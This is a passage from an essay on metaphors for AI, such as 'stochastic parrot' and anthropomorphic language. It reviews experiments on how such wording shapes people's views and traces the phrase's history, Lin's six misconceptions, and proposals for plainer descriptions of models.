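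A further 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became much less favourable (Bayes factor about 147,000). They also became less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor 37), though this result is less secure because they answered different questions about testing before and after reading. So a single text can change people's views, which makes it harder to attribute the other result to inattention. Hou and colleagues also report strong evidence that the warnings led people to write about AI in more human-like terms, but the Bayes factor for this, 2.671, is lower than one they elsewhere call weak.

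An earlier experiment on trust gave a similar result. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 954 people to read human-like or mechanical descriptions of invented products. Overall, the human-like descriptions didn't make people more likely to trust the products, and the type of product seemed to matter more. Bender, who objects to such language herself, co-wrote the paper. Lin lists it among studies in which human-like cues in a chatbot's interface changed people's judgements of accuracy and risk, but that description is hard to reconcile with the paper's main finding.

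A metaphor may matter more when people then use the system it describes. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), researchers told some participants that a travel chatbot was modelled after a "shrewd travel executive". Other participants got one of three other metaphors, which differed in warmth and competence, or no metaphor. The researchers then compared what participants expected of the chatbot with how they rated it after using it. Cheng and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that people broadly prefer AI systems introduced with metaphors that suggest lower competence. One explanation is that these systems more easily meet the expectations people form of them.

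None of these experiments compared calling AI a parrot with calling it a mirror or a library, and the results may not carry over to those descriptions. Hou and colleagues kept the content the same and changed only the wording, but calling AI a thief adds an accusation. In that respect it is closer to the articles about catastrophic risks, which did change people's views. The experiments with written descriptions also provide little evidence about the effect of hearing the same description every day for years. Hou and colleagues do not rule out a slow effect of this kind, or an effect too small for their sample to detect.

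### How "stochastic parrot" became a slogan

The phrase became famous partly because of a dispute at Google in late 2020, before the paper came out in 2021. Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team and had co-written the paper, to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She refused to do either without further discussion and said she would otherwise plan to leave. The next day, Google told her that it accepted her resignation, but she and her supporters said it had fired her. Employees protested, and many people first heard of the paper because of her departure.

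The paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" used it in a wider case against ever larger models, only part of which was about meaning. By December 2022, the phrase was familiar enough for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to joke in a tweet, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The American Dialect Society chose it as its AI-related word of the year for 2023. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025) notes that Altman's line became the title of an academic article, and takes this as a sign of how far the metaphor had spread.

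The Algorithmic Bridge's *On the Dangers of Overused AI Metaphors* describes the change from a sympathetic reader's point of view. The writer found the phrase illuminating when people first applied it to GPT-3, but two years later he saw it as a sign of which side somebody was on. He makes the same complaint about people on the other side, who say that brains are only prediction machines too. Altman's joke is a good example, because in it he responds to the phrase and ignores the argument behind it.

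Some people now also hear "stochastic parrot" as an insult to AI. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) treats another such insult, "clanker", as a sign of public unease. An insult can still be accurate, but listeners have to guess what the speaker means by "stochastic parrot". The speaker may mean that models have no communicative intent, that they only recombine surface patterns, or simply that she dislikes them. This history relies on prominent examples, and nobody cited here has counted how often people use the phrase in each sense.

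### Lin's six misconceptions

Lin thinks experts hold folk theories as well. He says a slogan becomes a folk theory when people detach it from its original purpose and treat one real feature of a model as an explanation of everything the model does. He traces six such misconceptions to people forgetting his four distinctions. Two of the six are pairs of opposite errors.

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it confuses |
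|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete or parrots | Pretraining consists of predicting the next token | The training objective and the deployed system |
| Models give the average of the internet | Pretraining fits the patterns of a large body of text | The learned distribution and a single sample |
| Models just memorise their data | They do reproduce some passages word for word | The weights, the context and outside storage |
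| A chatbot remembers everything about its user, or nothing | The weights stay fixed, but a product may store conversations | The same three kinds of memory |
| Post-training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Many products do have separate filters | Changes to the weights and filters outside them |
| Models think like humans, or understand nothing | They do many tasks without a human-like mind | Competence and agency |

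Misunderstanding what a chatbot remembers about its users has practical consequences. A user who thinks it remembers nothing may type in a patient's details, even though the company logs the conversation. Others may expect a correction to last because they think the chatbot learns from every chat, when its weights haven't changed. Lin advises both kinds of user to ask where a particular product stores information, who can see it, and whether the company will train on it later.

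Lin applies his scheme to the rules that academic publishers set for authors. SAGE, for example, warns that some language models may have training data only up to a certain year, "potentially resulting in incorrect or incomplete knowledge of a topic". It is true that a model's weights contain nothing about later events, but the deployed system may also search the web. An author who confuses the two might judge whether an answer is complete by the date on which training stopped, and so reject a good answer from a system that had just fetched the latest papers, or trust a newer model that had fetched nothing. Lin would have the author ask whether the system relied only on its weights or also searched for current sources, and how the main claims were checked.

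SAGE's sentence is true as written, because it says "some" and "potentially", but Lin objects to what it implies. He also lists the example under the misconception about the average of the internet, where it fits poorly because a cutoff date has nothing to do with averages. His distinction between the weights and other kinds of memory would explain the error better.

He has a stronger case against another statement, that these systems are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking", which he attributes to both SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science. The statement turns a disputed claim about minds into a rule for authors, without identifying any task they shouldn't use a model for. It is also unclear how the claim applies to a system that has settled open mathematical conjectures.

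Lin's paper is a conceptual analysis with no data of its own, and it doesn't show that the wording of these policies led any author or editor to make a worse decision. Lin cites a study in which about 70% of journals had an AI policy. AI-assisted writing kept increasing, with no detectable difference between journals with a policy and those without. If having a policy doesn't visibly change how much authors use AI, rewording it probably won't either, though clearer wording might still help authors check what they submit.

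A description can matter more when someone has to assign blame. Lin cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be responsible separately from the airline, and held the airline liable.

### Metaphors in the laboratory

In *The Metaphors of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a column in *Science*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that metaphors guide how scientists study these systems as well as how the public sees them. Researchers who think of a model as a mind will give it tests designed for people and interpret the scores as they would a person's. For example, a law graduate who passes the bar exam can probably also interview a client, but the exam doesn't test this skill, so a model's score is no evidence that the model has it.

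Metaphors for a model influence which tests researchers run. Someone who thinks of a model as a compressed copy of its training data will look for stored passages, while someone who thinks of it as a simulator will vary the character in the prompt. Both will find supporting evidence, because models do store some passages and do imitate characters, but each may wrongly take that evidence as confirmation of the whole metaphor.

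Freire and colleagues point out that experts often assume what they are supposed to prove when they describe a model with verbs such as "understand". Even the grammar of "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" suggests a speaker who means it. Lin cites research showing that anthropomorphic language has become more common in computer science papers, and that news reports about the papers use even more of it. Showing that this change in wording also changed researchers' expectations would require other evidence.

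### Seeing people as language models

In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) defines the term as the biased belief that human thought works like a large language model. He proposes two ways this belief might spread. People may notice that models and humans produce similar language and infer that similar processes lie behind it. They may also start to describe their own minds with terms such as "training data" and "hallucination", as earlier generations did with terms from hydraulics and computing.

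Capraro objects to the inference because similar outputs can come from very different processes. People talk as creatures with bodies, needs and obligations, and they can be held responsible for what they say. He accepts that people also predict, imitate and recombine, so he counts the comparison as a bias only when someone treats these similarities as a general theory of the mind.

One possible harm, he suggests, is that employers may find it natural to replace workers they see as producers of text. Another is that doctors may give too much weight to what patients say, so a patient who describes her symptoms fluently could seem well even though she is visibly getting worse.

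Capraro presents these as hypotheses and says there is no direct evidence yet of how common LLMorphism is or what effects it has. Altman's tweet shows that the idea is in circulation, but we can't tell from a joke what he believes, let alone what the public believes. The survey by Cheng and colleagues doesn't measure LLMorphism either, because LLMorphism is the reverse of comparing AI to a brain. Researchers could test the hypotheses better by asking people every month for the best metaphor for how *thinking* works, or by having some of them read about next-word prediction before judging a person's responsibility or skill.

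Such a study could measure how many people think the mind works like a language model, but the definition of the bias would still be a problem, because calling people biased requires knowing how far they are wrong. Capraro has a strong case when people ignore bodies and emotions altogether. It is less clear that people are biased if they claim only that predicting words plays a large part in producing speech.

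### Better metaphors or plain statements

So and colleagues want designers to replace the human-like metaphor with better ones. They argue that the interface presents a chatbot as a person through turn-taking and artificial pauses for thought, while the warning that it makes mistakes may appear in the smallest type on the screen. They think a good metaphor would make the differences between models and people as obvious as the similarities, help users anticipate failures, and draw attention to the data and labour behind the system. One example is a physical stochastic parrot that sits on the user's shoulder as a reminder that its words are imitations.

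The paper doesn't test whether these design proposals improve anyone's judgement. Building a single metaphor into a product is also risky, as the parrot shows. It would discourage users from confiding in the device as a friend, but it wouldn't help them judge when the device's arithmetic is reliable, and it might lead them to underestimate a system that can write and run a program.

The alternative to metaphor is to state what the system is, what task it performed and what the evidence shows. Freire and colleagues recommend describing specific capacities, and Lin would also describe the tools, settings and sources of information. For example, a writer can name the model and the book, give the prompt the researchers used and report how much of the text they recovered, instead of calling the model a copying machine. Readers can check such a statement, and it doesn't imply anything about other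 books.

Plain statements are longer, and hard to understand for someone who doesn't know what a model is. They also can't avoid metaphor entirely, since "memory", "training" and "learning" first described what people and animals do. The Algorithmic Bridge accepts that nobody can explain the limits of a comparison every time, and asks only that people do it now and then. That seems a reasonable rule for conversation and teaching, where a metaphor can introduce the subject if someone soon explains where it fails.

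The plain statement is better for policies, product documentation and research claims, but the experiments suggest its value lies in the information it adds. Hou and colleagues removed human-like wording without adding information, and readers' views hardly changed. If a company stops saying its chatbot "thinks" but doesn't publish how often the chatbot is wrong, its customers will probably be no better informed.

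Lin describes two medical trials of GPT-4. In the first, doctors with access to the model scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a follow-up with the same cases, the doctor and the model assessed each patient independently, and the model then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. These doctors scored between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% for those with conventional resources. Lin attributes the improvement to the new way of working, since the model was the same. A hospital deciding how its doctors should use such a system needs to know about that difference, and calling the model a parrot or a colleague wouldn't reveal it.
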